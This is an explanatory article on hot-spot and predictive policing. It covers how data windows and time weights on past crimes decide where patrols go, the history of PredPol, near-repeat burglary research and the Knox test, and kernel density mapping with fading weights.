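# Hot-spot policing and predictive policing: how the age of crime data changes where police are sent

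## What the two approaches do with past crimes

Hot-spot policing concentrates patrols on hot spots, small areas with much more recorded crime than most of the city. Place-based predictive policing also sends patrols to small areas, but it picks them with a statistical model that forecasts where crime will happen over the next shift or day. Both rely on the fact that crime clusters. For its April 2026 plan to halve knife crime, the UK government divided England and Wales into 1.46 million hexagons of about 0.1 square kilometres each, and found that all the knife crime police had recorded in a year fell in under 2.5 percent of them. This is partly because knife crime is fairly rare, so it would fall in a small share of the hexagons even if it were spread at random. But three hexagons in central Birmingham had 18 or 19 knife offences each, which chance alone would be very unlikely to produce.

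The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, defines predictive policing more widely, as using analytical techniques to identify likely places, times or people for police to act on. Systems that score named people use different data from place-based forecasting and raise different objections. Place-based forecasting is much closer to hot-spot policing. The institute finds it hard to say what the algorithms add to a well-drawn pin map, because the forecasts that worked mostly sent officers where crime was already concentrated.

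Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, distinguish the two approaches by how they handle time. In their account, hot-spot policing usually takes only recent crimes and measures their density, without considering their dates any further. PredPol, the best-known forecasting product, uses a longer record and gives newer crimes more weight. This is a good first description, but practice does not always fit it.

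### From a burglary report to a patrol map

*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, by Mohler, Short and colleagues, describes the whole path from a crime report to a patrol. The researchers tested the model behind PredPol in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013, and compared its forecasts with maps that the department's crime analysts drew.

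Suppose a resident of the North Hollywood division reports a burglary at nine on a Tuesday evening. The report enters the records management system, the department's database of incidents. Once an hour, a program on the database's server encrypts the address, date, time and crime type of each new report and sends them to cloud servers. The model does not require information about the victim or a suspect. The cloud servers then geocode the report, using Google's mapping service to turn the address into coordinates, which place the burglary in one cell, a square of 150 by 150 metres. The researchers chose that size to match a city block in Foothill, another of the trial divisions.

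At four in the morning, the software re-estimates its settings from the past 365 days of crimes and gives every cell a score for each of the day's two shifts. Tuesday's burglary raises its cell's score in two ways. It adds to the cell's total for the year, which raises the background rate, the part of the estimated risk that does not change from day to day. It also adds a temporary boost that is largest right after the crime and then fades.

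The software ranks the cells and keeps the top twenty. North Hollywood covers about 65 square kilometres, or roughly 2,900 cells, so those twenty make up 0.69 percent of the division. The cell ranked twenty-first gets no directed patrol, so a modest change in how much an old burglary counts can determine whether a street near the cut-off gets directed patrol.

Before the six o'clock shift, a patrol commander prints the map and the nearest cross streets for each box, and officers get copies at roll call. In the trial, commanders encouraged officers to "get in the box" when they had time and let them choose their tactics. Officers logged each arrival and departure on the terminals in their cars.

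On about half the days, chosen at random, the officers carried an analyst's map instead. They didn't know there were two kinds of map, because the analyst's twenty boxes looked the same on paper. The analyst spent an hour and a half to two hours a day studying crime maps and recent reports before placing the boxes. Both approaches used the same department's crime reports and produced the same kind of printout, but they chose the box locations differently.

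### The data window and the time weight

The two most important choices in that step are the data window, which is the stretch of past days whose crimes are counted, and the time weight, which is how much a past crime counts given its age. In a made-up case, cell A had six burglaries in the past year, the latest two months ago, and cell B had two, both in the past week. A one-year window that weights all burglaries equally ranks A higher. B ranks higher if the window is one week, or if the weight falls fast enough with age.

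| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Patrol goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past 7 days, all crimes equal | 0 | 2 | B |
| Past 365 days, all crimes equal | 6 | 2 | A |
| Past 365 days, crimes over a month old count half | 3 | 2 | A |
| Past 365 days, crimes over a month old count a quarter | 1.5 | 2 | B |

In the bottom two rows, the window is the same but the patrol still goes to a different place. The choices of window and weighting also overlap, because a short window is a crude way to weight crimes by age. A seven-day window counts a burglary in full for a week and then not at all.

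Calling a method "hot-spot" or "predictive" does not determine how a police force uses past crimes. The Los Angeles analysts worked from seven-day crime maps, in keeping with COMPSTAT, a management system in which police commanders review recent crime figures and answer for them. They looked for small clusters of fresh crimes that might grow, rather than simply choosing the places with the highest seven-day counts. Mohler and colleagues later compared the analysts' boxes with the top cells on simple counts of the past 3, 7, 14, 21 and 28 days. In North Hollywood, 20 percent of the boxes matched the three-day map and another 15 percent matched only the seven-day one, while 60 percent matched none of the five. In Foothill, 87 percent matched none. Many of the unmatched boxes were next to a high-count cell, so the analysts may have been allowing for crime to spread to nearby streets. Some boxes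 probably came from street-level intelligence.

In Kent, in south-east England, the researchers compared forecasts but did not send patrols to the forecast areas. The analyst there paid even less attention to dates, and worked mainly from the homes, workplaces and associates of prolific offenders. A recent burglary mattered most if it was near one of those places.

Researchers who study hot-spot policing often use far more history. Mohler and colleagues report that other studies select their hot spots from one to two years of data. They chose 365 days for their own model partly to be consistent with those studies, and they call the choice subjective. Before the Philadelphia foot patrol experiment, a well-known test of hot-spot policing, the researchers ranked places on three years of crime. They gave older crimes less weight without using a forecasting product, counting the most recent year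 in full, the year before at 0.5 and the earliest at 0.25. The selected places stayed the same throughout the experiment.

Semsar and colleagues, who simulated patrols in Baltimore, take one month of crime data as the usual hot-spot practice. They map crime with kernel density estimation (KDE), which spreads each past crime over the surrounding area and adds up the results into a smooth surface. Periods of one month and of one to two years probably suit different jobs. An analyst briefing tonight's shift wants recent crimes, whereas a researcher choosing places to treat for many months wants stable hot spots.

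If PredPol with a year of data outperforms a KDE map made from one month of data, the cause could be the lower weight it gives older crimes or the eleven extra months. Semsar and colleagues therefore also ran KDE on a year of crimes, so that the amount of data is close to PredPol's and the main difference is how each method handles time.

Sometimes the records limit the choice. Safer Streets' *Crime Concentration Explorer* (2025), a demonstration tool for police areas in the UK, lets the user map three years of crime together or look at specific months. It uses public data that give only the month of each crime, so no one could use them to calculate a weight that fades over days.

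### The history of PredPol

Predictive policing became a common term in the late 2000s, when William Bratton, then chief of the Los Angeles police, began working with federal officials on crime forecasting. In 2009 the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Department of Justice, funded seven agencies to develop models. PredPol grew out of a collaboration between the Los Angeles police and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) around 2010. Its model came from seismology, where researchers use it to forecast aftershocks.

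PredPol launched in 2012, while the Los Angeles trials were still running. Its founders, the UCLA anthropologist Jeff Brantingham and the mathematician George Mohler, both co-wrote the trial paper. Several of the paper's authors had a financial stake in PredPol, which the R Street Institute considers a reason to treat the favourable results with more caution. Atlanta tried the software in two zones in 2013 and then adopted it citywide. PredPol eventually became the most widely used predictive policing software in the United States.

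Outsiders got a good view of PredPol's reach only because reporters found its forecasts in an unsecured cloud folder. For The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), they downloaded 7.4 million forecasts, going back to February 2018. Removing likely test runs and agencies with under six months of forecasts left 5.9 million, covering 38 American agencies. The company objected to the analysis but did not dispute that the forecasts were real.

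The Los Angeles police dropped PredPol in 2020, after the department's inspector general found too little data to show whether it reduced crime. That year Santa Cruz, California, where the company had its headquarters, became the first US city to ban predictive policing. The company changed its name to Geolitica in March 2021. In its announcement, published in Santa Cruz Tech Beat's *Geolitica* (2021), the company explained that the term "predictive policing" had come to cover facial recognition and forecasts about individuals as well.

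In August 2023, the chief executive of SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot-detection system ShotSpotter, told investors that the company was negotiating to buy parts of Geolitica. Techdirt's *ShotSpotter Looking To Compound Bad Cop Tech Ideas By Acquiring Predictive Policing* (2023) cites a WIRED report that the deal covered staff, patents and customers. SoundThinking said Geolitica would shut down at the end of that year.

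### What police use in 2025 and 2026

The R Street Institute's 2026 overview concludes that standalone predictive policing has largely receded in the United States, and that vendors now include forecasting in broader police software packages. The clearest case is SoundThinking, which acquired HunchLab, a rival to PredPol. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reports that by 2018 SoundThinking was offering predictive policing as an add-on to gunshot detection.

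SoundThinking's current patrol product is ResourceRouter. SoundThinking (2025) reported that the product's customer count more than doubled in 2024, but did not give the count. According to the company's *ResourceRouter* page, the software produces daily forecasts for serious crimes such as robbery, burglary and car theft, with a separate model for each type. It combines past crimes with the season, the weather, upcoming events and the locations of places that sell alcohol. It leaves out misdemeanours and nuisance offences, because records of those depend heavily on where officers already are, and it limits how often it assigns patrols to the same location. The page does not specify how far back the crime data goes or how the models weight crimes by age.

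Some American cities have used risk terrain modelling, which forecasts crime from features of a place such as bus stops, liquor stores and vacant buildings. It can identify a street as risky before anyone reports a crime there, so its forecasts depend much less on the age of past crimes.

In England and Wales, most of the public money has gone to hot-spot patrols. Until this spring, the main source was the Home Office's Hotspot Action Fund. Nottinghamshire received about £1.5 million for 2025/26 and chose twenty areas for extra patrols, which officers worked as overtime, according to Nottinghamshire PCC's *£1.5m funding boost helps combat serious violence and antisocial behaviour* (2025). (A police and crime commissioner, or PCC, is the elected official who oversees a local force.) Most of the money paid for officers' time. Cambridgeshire PCC's *Hotspot Action Fund Awards 2025-26* lists £708,757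 for patrol staff and a supervising inspector, against £40,718 for software and an analyst.

The government then cancelled the fund, with payments to end on 31 March 2026. Hertfordshire's police and crime commissioner, Jonathan Ash-Edwards, opposed the decision and warned that the county could lose up to 25,000 hours of patrols a year.

A narrower programme followed within days. In the UK government's *Knife crime hotspots to see surge in police operations*, published on 9 April, ministers promised more patrols, cameras and knife arches in the worst places for knife crime, and said the Home Office had shared its hexagon map with the police. This year £26.25 million goes to 27 police force areas that together have 90 percent of knife crime in England and Wales. In the London borough of Lambeth, the map showed two hexagons with many offences. Police and the council then identified the streets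 and junctions involved, and found that mobile phone robberies were the main cause.

The published hexagon map is a simple hot-spot map, showing the number of offences recorded from April 2024 to March 2025. The UK government wants the next version to forecast crime as well. In *AI to help police catch criminals before they strike*, from August 2025, it asked researchers and companies to build a map of England and Wales that can "detect, track and predict" crime, with prototypes due by April 2026 and full operation by 2030. In the second phase, described in *£50m research and innovation programme launched to make Britain’s streets safer*, the national research funder, UKRI, will support a street-level map of knife crime, theft, anti-social behaviour and violence against women and girls, and pilot projects that deal with knife crime first. The August 2025 announcement also proposes using information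 about the behaviour of known offenders, which would add data on people to what has so far been a map of places.

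## Lasting and temporary crime risk

How much an old burglary should count depends on why crimes cluster, and criminologists have two accounts of this. On the flag account, some places stay attractive to offenders for years, such as a row of houses with back doors onto an ungated alley. A burglary there flags the lasting risk but does not change it, and the next burglar may have no connection to the first. On the boost account, the burglary itself raises the risk for a while, because the burglar now knows the way in, the layout and what is left to take, and may come back or try the house next door. Both accounts can be true of the same street. Tseloni and Pease (2003), in *Repeat Personal Victimization*, use the statistical terms heterogeneity for the first and event dependence for the second, and describe the two as intertwined.

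Under both the flag and boost accounts, a burgled house is more likely than average to be burgled again. Suppose a street has 100 houses, where ten face a 50 percent chance of burglary each year and ninety face a 2 percent chance, for an average risk of 6.8 percent. In the first year, burglars would hit about seven houses, five of them among the risky ten. Those seven would face an average risk of about 37 percent in the second year, even though the first burglary did not raise the risk at any of them. Under the flag account, a house's risk stays level for as long as the house stays attractive to burglars, while under the boost account, the added risk is largest right after the crime and then fades.

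### Evidence for lasting risk

The best-known evidence comes from counting crimes on street segments, meaning both sides of a street between two intersections. Weisburd proposed in *The Law of Crime Concentration and the Criminology of Place* that, for a fixed measure of crime and size of place, the share of places that accounts for a given share of crime will fall within a narrow range. In five large cities, half of the crime on street segments occurred on 4.2 percent (Sacramento) to 6 percent (Cincinnati) of the segments. In three small American cities, the range was 2.1 to 3.5 percent.

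In Seattle, the share of street segments that accounted for half of each year's crime stayed between 4.6 and 5.8 percent from 1989 to 2004, even though the city recorded about 28,500 fewer incidents in 2004 than in 1989.

These yearly figures don't prove that particular streets stay dangerous, because they would look the same if the worst streets changed every year. In an earlier study that Weisburd cites, he and his colleagues pooled 14 years of Seattle crime and found half of it on 4.5 percent of street segments. If the hot spots had moved much from year to year, pooling the years would have spread the crime over many more streets. In Boston, gun violence between 1980 and 2008 also stayed concentrated on fewer than 5 percent of segments and intersections.

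*Re-Examining the Law of Crime Concentration*, by Chalfin, Kaplan and Cuellar, examines the objection that crime can look concentrated because there are few crimes and many streets, as is partly the case on the knife crime map. This can't explain much of the Seattle result for all crimes together. The city had about 106,000 incidents a year on 24,000 segments, and if they had fallen at random, roughly a third of the segments would have accounted for half of them. The objection matters much more for single crime types. In Minneapolis, all of a year's robbery calls came from 2.2 percent of places, but there may not have been enough robberies to cover many more.

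### Near repeats and the Knox test

The evidence for temporary risk comes mostly from studies of burglary. A near repeat is a crime that follows soon after another one close by. Johnson, Bowers and colleagues (2009) summarise a decade of research on near repeats in *Predictive Mapping of Crime by ProMap*. They report that homes up to 400 metres from a burglary can face a higher risk for up to two months. They compare burglars to grazing animals, which eat the best food in one patch and move on when it runs low. Hot spots would then be "slippery", moving to nearby streets as burglars do.

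To find near repeats, researchers have to show that burglaries cluster in space and time together, beyond what bad streets and bad months would produce separately. Most use the Knox test, which the epidemiologist George Knox devised in the 1960s to look for contagion in childhood leukaemia. Johnson, Bernasco and colleagues, in *Space-Time Patterns of Risk*, applied it to two areas in each of five countries. One was the Wirral, in north-west England, where they went through these steps:

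1. They paired each of the year's 2,545 burglaries with every other one, which makes about 3.2 million pairs, and measured the distance and the number of days between the two.
2. They sorted the pairs into bands of 100 metres and 14 days, up to 2 kilometres and six months, and left out pairs at the same address. The closest band, under 100 metres and 14 days, held 366 pairs.
3. They shuffled the dates at random among the burglaries, kept the locations fixed, and counted the pairs again.
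4. They repeated the shuffle 999 times. The median count in the closest band was 296.
5. They divided 366 by 296 to get a Knox ratio of 1.24. No shuffle produced a count above 366, which puts the probability of a chance result at one in a thousand.

The third step makes the test useful because the shuffle preserves the number of burglaries on each street and each date, and removes only the link between place and date. A street that always has many burglaries therefore can't produce a high ratio by itself. About four-fifths of the close pairs in the Wirral would be there without any near-repeat effect. A ratio of 1.24 doesn't mean that a burglary raises the neighbours' risk by 24 percent, because the ratio measures the surplus of close pairs, which doesn't rise in proportion to the risk.

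In all ten areas, the closest band had the highest ratio, and the excess risk extended at least 200 metres and lasted at least two weeks. It lasted about two weeks in seven areas, about four in Canberra and The Hague, and about eight in Philadelphia. It extended 200 metres in Philadelphia and 1,200 in Canberra. The duration in the estimate of 400 metres and two months is therefore closer to the longest found than to a typical one. A force that used another city's figures could easily misjudge how quickly the risk fades.

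### Why the same pattern can have two causes

The Knox test rules out fixed differences between streets as the explanation for clustering, but not differences that change over time. Suppose burglars are busy in the north of a city in spring and in the south in autumn, because of building work, student terms or something else unrelated to earlier burglaries. Burglaries that are close together will then also tend to be close in date. Shuffling the dates spreads each area's burglaries over the whole year, so the real data will contain more pairs that are close in both place and date than the shuffled data, and the result will look like contagion.

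In *The Burglary Boost*, Ornstein and Hammond (2016) simulated a city of 10,000 blocks in which no burglary affected any other. Every 30 days they picked an area of 20 by 20 blocks at random and raised its burglary risk. The larger the increase, the more often the Knox test gave a significant result. With a thirtyfold increase, the ratio of observed to expected pairs of burglaries was 4.71 within one day and two blocks, and it fell steadily at longer times and distances, much as it does in real burglary data. The simulation had no contagion, but a reader could take this pattern as evidence of contagion that was strongest in the first day and within two blocks.

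They also found that comparing results from different lengths of data can reveal the problem. In simulations with a real boost and constant relative risks, the average ratio was the same however many months of data they analysed. When relative risks shifted, the ratio rose with the length of the data. They then split more than a decade of burglaries in Washington, DC, into periods of different lengths. The average ratio was about 1.1 for single months and 1.4 for whole years. Over that decade, burglary had fallen north-west of the Anacostia River and stayed level or risen slightly to the south-east, which is the kind of shift that would inflate the ratios for longer periods.

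This weakens the five-country results, because all ten datasets covered at least a year. Some of the Wirral's surplus is probably slow change rather than burglars coming back. But the boost doesn't disappear. About a third of the single months in Washington still gave a significant ratio, when chance alone would give about one in twenty. Some of this could come from weekly routines, since burglars tend to hit homes on weekdays and businesses at night and on weekends. An earlier simulation in *Repeat Burglary Victimisation* (Johnson, 2008) also supports a mixture of lasting and temporary risk. Differences in how attractive targets were could reproduce where burglaries clustered, but reproducing the timing of repeats also required a contagion-like process.

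### Who commits the second burglary

An experiment that caused burglaries on randomly chosen streets would show whether one burglary temporarily raises the risk of others nearby, but it would be unethical. The next best evidence is who committed each burglary. If the boost account is right, the same offender should often commit both a burglary and its near repeat, and this should become less common as the time between them grows.

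Bernasco (2008), in *Them Again?*, compared every pair of burglaries in a set of 3,624 solved cases from in and around The Hague between 1996 and 2004, and calculated how often the two burglaries shared at least one offender.

| Time between burglaries | Same address | 1–100 m apart | 101–200 m | 301–400 m | Over 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 days | 98% | 89% | 71% | 50% | 2% |
| 8–15 days | 83% | 57% | 55% | 36% | 1% |
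| 16–31 days | 93% | 48% | 33% | 23% | 1% |
| 32–62 days | 92% | 23% | 13% | 7% | 0% |
| 63–92 days | 70% | 14% | 5% | 4% | 0% |
| Over 92 days | 31% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

For burglaries within 100 metres of each other, the share involving the same offender falls from 89 percent in the first week to 3 percent after three months. The two accounts together would predict this, since the same people return in the short run and different people find the same streets attractive in the long run. For burglaries at the same address, the share dips in the second week and then recovers. Bernasco suggests that burglars may be waiting for the household to replace what they stole.

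Bernasco acknowledges that the percentages are too high. Police had solved only about 6 percent of the area's recorded burglaries, and those aren't a random sample. Once officers arrest someone, they look for other burglaries by the same person, starting with recent ones nearby. Pairs of burglaries by different offenders are more likely to stay unsolved and drop out of the data. Bernasco therefore puts more weight on the regular decline than on any single figure. Interviews with burglars avoid this bias, and in those he reviews, between 31 and 76 percent admitted returning to a property they had already burgled.

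Even a perfect record of who committed each burglary would leave some doubt about whether one burglary leads to another. A burglar who spends a month working through a neighbourhood will produce many pairs of burglaries by the same offender, whether or not success at the first house prompted the second. The difference hardly matters for planning patrols, because the risk is temporary in both cases and a recent burglary is a sign of it.

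### Differences between types of crime

Researchers have found near repeats beyond burglary. *Near repeat analysis*, a guide by the criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe, lists street robbery, vehicle theft, shootings and insurgent attacks in Iraq. But researchers can't use the test to rank these by how much of the risk is temporary, because the studies use different distances, periods and cities, and all of them have the problem with shifting risks.

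The evidence for a boost is strongest for burglary, the only crime with offender data and interviews as well as Knox results. Burglary is also relatively spread out. In Minneapolis, burglary calls came from 11 percent of places, compared with 2.7 percent for vehicle theft and 2.2 percent for robbery, although these shares also depend on the number of calls. Gun violence seems to involve a lot of both temporary and lasting risk. It showed near repeats in Philadelphia and stayed concentrated on the same small set of streets in Boston for almost three decades.

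The balance between lasting and temporary risk may also vary within burglary. Earlier work reviewed by Johnson and colleagues found more repeats at the same address in poorer areas and more near repeats in wealthier ones. This may be because richer households can afford better locks after a burglary, which makes their neighbours easier targets.

Only Caetano and Maheshri (2018), in *Identifying dynamic spillovers of crime with a causal approach to model selection*, compare crime types with a method designed to isolate cause and effect. They used all the crimes reported in Dallas from 2000 to 2007. Because nothing had changed crime levels at random, they relied on a statistical test to choose a regression model that could support causal conclusions. They found some evidence that certain types of crime lead to more crime of the same type, but no evidence that less severe crimes lead to more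 severe ones. If that holds elsewhere, giving extra weight to last week's graffiti would do little to improve a robbery forecast.

*Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (Moews, December 2025) measures how the mix of crimes within hot spots changed. Despite its title, it does not directly measure lasting and temporary risk. Moews identified eight hot spots that together held about 30 percent of serious crimes in Chicago from 2001 to 2022. The mix differed between hot spots, and some of it shifted abruptly in 2020. In the Loop, the downtown business district, theft's share of crime dropped sharply and burglary's jumped as the lockdown emptied shops and offices. Arson rose there too, partly because of the unrest after the killing of George Floyd.

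These findings don't separate flags (lasting differences in risk between places) from boosts (temporary increases in risk after a crime). Moews drew the hot spots once, from all 22 years together, so the analysis can't show whether they moved. But the Loop is a real example of what Ornstein and Hammond warn about, because its risk changed for reasons unrelated to any earlier burglary. The change was far slower than a near-repeat effect but far quicker than the decades over which a street's crime risk persists.

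### What this means for recent data

If all risk were lasting, a burglary from eleven months ago would be as informative as one from yesterday. The best method would count them equally and use as long a data window as possible, because most cells have so few burglaries in any one month that the count is largely chance. If all risk were temporary, records more than a couple of months old would be nearly useless for planning tonight's patrol. Shifts like the one in the Loop fall between the two, and are better handled by dropping records from before the change and keeping later ones.

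In the earlier made-up case, cell A had three times as many burglaries over the year as cell B, but B's were more recent. B is the better place for a patrol only if its two recent burglaries have at least tripled its risk for the coming shift. That depends on how much a recent crime of that type raises risk in that city, and how quickly the increase fades.

Since both kinds of risk exist, it makes sense to keep a long record and give the newest crimes extra weight. ProMap, a mapping method from near-repeat researchers that favours recent and nearby burglaries, does this, as does the model behind PredPol. Police can also use the near-repeat pattern without knowing its cause. In Washington, about 27 percent of burglaries were followed by another within 200 metres in the next seven days, and a patrol in the right place could deter the second burglar, whoever he was.

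Some near repeats happen too soon for police to predict them from crime records, however the records are weighted. In earlier work, Bernasco found that a substantial share take place on the same night or day as the first burglary, as part of one continuous series. The burglar has often finished burgling the street before the first victim gets home and calls the police, so the first burglary is not yet in the records.

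## Kernel density maps with equal and with fading weights

Many police hot-spot maps use kernel density estimation (KDE), a method that came to crime mapping from the study of disease. Standard KDE ignores the dates of crimes, but with a small change it can use a long record and give the newest crimes extra weight.

### From points to a surface

KDE replaces each crime with a small mound centred on the crime's location, and then adds up the mounds. Porter and Reich (2012), in *Evaluating temporally weighted kernel density methods for predicting the next event location*, write the density at a place *s* as

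$$f(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K(d_i; h)$$

Here *n* is the number of crimes and *d<sub>i</sub>* is the distance from *s* to crime *i*. *K* is the kernel, the function that gives each mound its shape, and *h* is the bandwidth, which sets its width. Each mound has a volume of one, so dividing their sum by *n* gives the whole surface a volume of one too. The surface therefore shows how crime is distributed across the city, but not how much crime there is in total.

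A popular kernel in crime mapping is the quartic:

$$K(d; h) = \frac{3}{\pi h^2}\left(1 - \frac{d^2}{h^2}\right)^2 \quad \text{for } d \le h, \text{ and } 0 \text{ beyond}$$

With a bandwidth of 200 metres, a crime counts in full at its own location, 56 percent as much at 100 metres, 19 percent as much at 150 metres, and not at all at 200 metres or more. On a grid of 150-metre cells like the one in Los Angeles, a burglary at the centre of a cell therefore adds about a fifth as much to the cell next door as to its own. A bandwidth of 400 metres makes the mound twice as wide and a quarter as high, and the cell next door gets 74 percent as much as the cell with the burglary.

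The other common kernel is the Gaussian, or bell curve, which never reaches zero. Its bandwidth is a standard deviation, whereas the quartic's is the distance from the centre of the mound to its edge. Porter and Reich note that a quartic bandwidth has to be about 2.6 times a Gaussian one to produce a similar mound, so an analyst who enters 200 metres in two programs that use different kernels can get quite different maps.

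The last step is to calculate the density at the centre of each cell and rank the cells.

### Bandwidth and cell size

Analysts have had little guidance on these settings. Many accept the software's defaults or try several bandwidths and keep the map that looks best. Spencer Chainey describes a rule of thumb in *Crime mapping & modelling* (2013, edited by Trotta, Kasprzyk and Donnay). The cell size is the shorter side of a rectangle drawn around the area, divided by 150, and the bandwidth is five times the cell size. For Newcastle upon Tyne, in north-east England, this gives a cell size of about 90 metres and a bandwidth of about 450 metres.

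Chainey tested both settings on a year of Newcastle's burglaries and violent assaults. In one comparison, he drew maps from three months of crimes, marked the 1 percent of the district with the highest densities, and counted how many of the next three months' crimes fell in that area.

| Setting | Burglaries inside, of 329 | Assaults inside, of 459 |
|---|---|---|
| Cells of 30 m | 29 | 158 |
| Cells of 240 m | 28 | 153 |
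| Bandwidth of 100 m | 35 | 166 |
| Bandwidth of 800 m | 22 | 137 |

Cell size made little difference, but the narrow bandwidth did clearly better than the wide one. Chainey also used the prediction accuracy index (PAI), which divides the hit rate (the share of later crimes that fall inside the chosen cells) by the share of the total area that those cells cover. The gap looks larger on that measure, with a burglary PAI of 13.1 at 100 metres and 5.7 at 800. But he did not hold the area constant in that comparison. A narrow bandwidth probably also shrank the area that counted as hot, and small areas tend to have a higher PAI. Relative to their average, the burglary results at 100 metres varied about twice as much between periods as those at wider bandwidths.

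Hart and Zandbergen (2014), in *Kernel density estimation and hotspot mapping*, agree that cell size has little or no effect and that bandwidth has some effect. They found that the interpolation method, which in KDE means the shape of the kernel, has a considerable effect. This is surprising because statisticians usually expect the shape to matter much less than the bandwidth. One possible reason is that the same bandwidth in metres produces different amounts of smoothing with different kernels.

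An analyst can also estimate the bandwidth from the data. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *A Spatio-Temporal Kernel Density Estimation Framework for Predictive Crime Hotspot Mapping*, did this with 2,926 burglaries from the first ten months of 2011 in Baton Rouge, Louisiana. They left out one burglary at a time, estimated the density at its place and date from all the others, and chose the bandwidths that made the omitted burglaries most probable overall. These were 360 metres from east to west, 702 metres from north to south and 22 days in time. Because the estimates used burglaries from both before and after the omitted one, the 22 days describe how burglaries cluster in time, which is slightly different from how well old burglaries forecast new ones. Tuning for forecasts can make a large difference. *Scalable high-resolution forecasting of sparse spatiotemporal events with kernel methods*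 (2018) describes a winning entry in a crime forecasting contest run by the National Institute of Justice. The entry's largest gain came from replacing simple KDE with a version that used lagged crime data and kernels optimised for forecasting accuracy.

Smoothing also has a drawback at any bandwidth. Groff and La Vigne point out in *Forecasting the Future of Predictive Crime Mapping* that it fills in risk at places where nobody has reported a crime, so a close-up map of one neighbourhood often shows more crime than the police recorded there. This may be useful for patrols, given near repeats, but it misleads a resident who reads the map as a record of what happened on the street.

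### The data window as a time weight

The formula gives every crime in the calculation the same share, 1/*n*. But the data window already weights crimes by age, because each crime inside it has a weight of 1 and each older crime has a weight of 0. Mohler and colleagues report that analysts mapping short-term hot spots typically use a window of several weeks and move it forward as time passes.

Once the window counts as a weight, it is easy to replace it with something more gradual. Porter and Reich's general formula is

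$$f(s \mid t) = \sum_{i} w_i(t)\, K(d_i; h)$$

where *w<sub>i</sub>(t)* is the weight of crime *i* at the time *t* of the forecast. The left side is the density at place *s* if a crime happens at time *t*. The weights must add up to one for the surface to keep its volume of one, and this takes only a division by their total. The division changes every cell's score by the same factor, so it has no effect on the ranking.

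Rescaling the weights for each date does affect what an analyst can read from the map. Porter and Reich treat the rate of crime at a given time and place as a product, μ(*t*) × *f*(*s*|*t*), where μ(*t*) is the overall amount of crime and *f*(*s*|*t*) is how it is distributed across places. Hu and colleagues did not rescale their weights in this way. Their forecast for Baton Rouge in the first week of November 2011 shows burglary risk highest from the 1st to the 4th and weaker afterwards. At least part of that decline occurs because the forecast used no burglaries from after October, so the old ones lost weight with each further day into November, regardless of how many new burglaries would happen.

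### ProMap, exponential and yearly weights

ProMap, the near-repeat researchers' method, goes back to Bowers, Johnson and Pease (2004), in *Prospective Hot-Spotting*. They wanted each burglary to raise the scores around it by an amount that shrinks as its predictive power fades. In the version that Johnson and colleagues used in Liverpool, the score of a cell is

$$\sum_i \frac{1}{1 + c_i} \times \frac{1}{1 + e_i}$$

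where *c<sub>i</sub>* is the number of 50-metre cells between the burglary and the cell, and *e<sub>i</sub>* is the burglary's age in weeks. A burglary from a week ago counts half as much as one from today, and one from three weeks ago a quarter as much. At two months a burglary still counts about a tenth, and then the method drops it. ProMap therefore has both a fading weight and a window.

The distance and time limits have an empirical basis. Johnson and colleagues ran a Knox test on 1,662 earlier burglaries in the same part of Liverpool, and found more pairs up to 500 metres and two months apart than chance would produce. Bowers and colleagues had relied on research that put the distance at 400 metres. The Knox results don't determine how the weight falls within those limits, and the choice of units has a large effect. If age were measured in days rather than weeks, a week-old burglary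 would count an eighth as much as a new one instead of half as much. Hu and colleagues criticise ProMap's weights as too steep, but their steepness depends on the units used for distance and time.

Exponential weights are proportional to

$$e^{-a/\tau}$$

where *a* is the crime's age in days and τ is a constant, the mean of the exponential curve. Each crime loses the same proportion of its weight every day. With a mean of 15 days, this is about 6.4 percent a day, and the weight halves every ten days or so. It also makes the scores simple to update. The software can multiply yesterday's score for each cell by 0.936 and add the new crimes, without going back to the older records. Forecasters of crime totals for whole districts use the same idea under the name of exponential smoothing.

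The Philadelphia foot patrol experiment used the coarsest weights of the three, 1 for crimes from 2008, 0.5 for 2007 and 0.25 for 2006. All crimes in a calendar year had the same weight, so a robbery on 31 December 2007 counted half as much as one the next day. In *The Philadelphia Foot Patrol Experiment*, Ratcliffe, Taniguchi and colleagues (2011) explain that they wanted recent crimes to matter more but also to keep part of the long-term pattern, since many places have high crime for years. They assigned each homicide, aggravated assault and outdoor robbery to the nearest of the city's nearly 22,000 street intersections instead of using a kernel, then added up the weights and marked the top 220 corners. Police commanders then drew at least 120 possible patrol areas, each of which had to contain one of those corners.

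Fading weights require a date for each crime, but burglary victims often don't know when the break-in happened. A family that comes home today after two weeks away knows only that it happened during those 14 days. Porter and Reich average the weight over the whole interval, assuming that every moment in it is equally likely. With exponential weights and a mean of seven days, this burglary gets a weight of 0.43. If the police dated it to the day the family found it, it would get a weight of 1. The same error would make no difference on a 30-day map with equal weights.

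### Comparing windows with fading weights

If crimes happen at a steady rate of *r* a day, we can compare how much history a mean of 15 days and a window of 30 days use by calculating, for each method, the weighted average age of the crimes and the effective number of crimes behind the score.

For a window of *W* days, the average age is *W*/2 and the number of crimes is *rW*. For exponential weights, the average age is τ. Their effective number is less obvious, because the calculation includes every past crime but gives most of them almost no weight. A standard measure is

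$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum w_i)^2}{\sum w_i^2}$$

The effective number of crimes, *n*<sub>eff</sub>, equals the plain count when all the weights are equal and is close to one when one crime has nearly all the weight. If crimes occur independently, chance alone moves a score by roughly 1/√*n*<sub>eff</sub> of its size, so a score based on four effective crimes can easily be off by half.

If crimes occur at a steady rate *r*, the exponential weights add up to *r*τ. Their squares fade twice as fast and add up to *r*τ/2, so the effective number of crimes is (*r*τ)² ÷ (*r*τ/2) = 2*r*τ. A window of length *W* = 2τ has the same effective number of crimes and the same average age. Exponential weights with a mean of 15 days therefore match a 30-day window, and those with a mean of 7 days match a 14-day window.

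The same calculation works for the other weights. The last column gives the effective number as days' worth of crime at the steady rate.

| Weights | Average age (days) | Effective days of crime |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 7 days | 7 | 14 |
| ProMap formula, age in days, 60-day limit | 14 | 17 |
| 30-day window | 15 | 30 |
| Exponential, mean 15 days | 15 | 30 |
| ProMap formula, age in weeks, 60-day limit | 20 | 40 |
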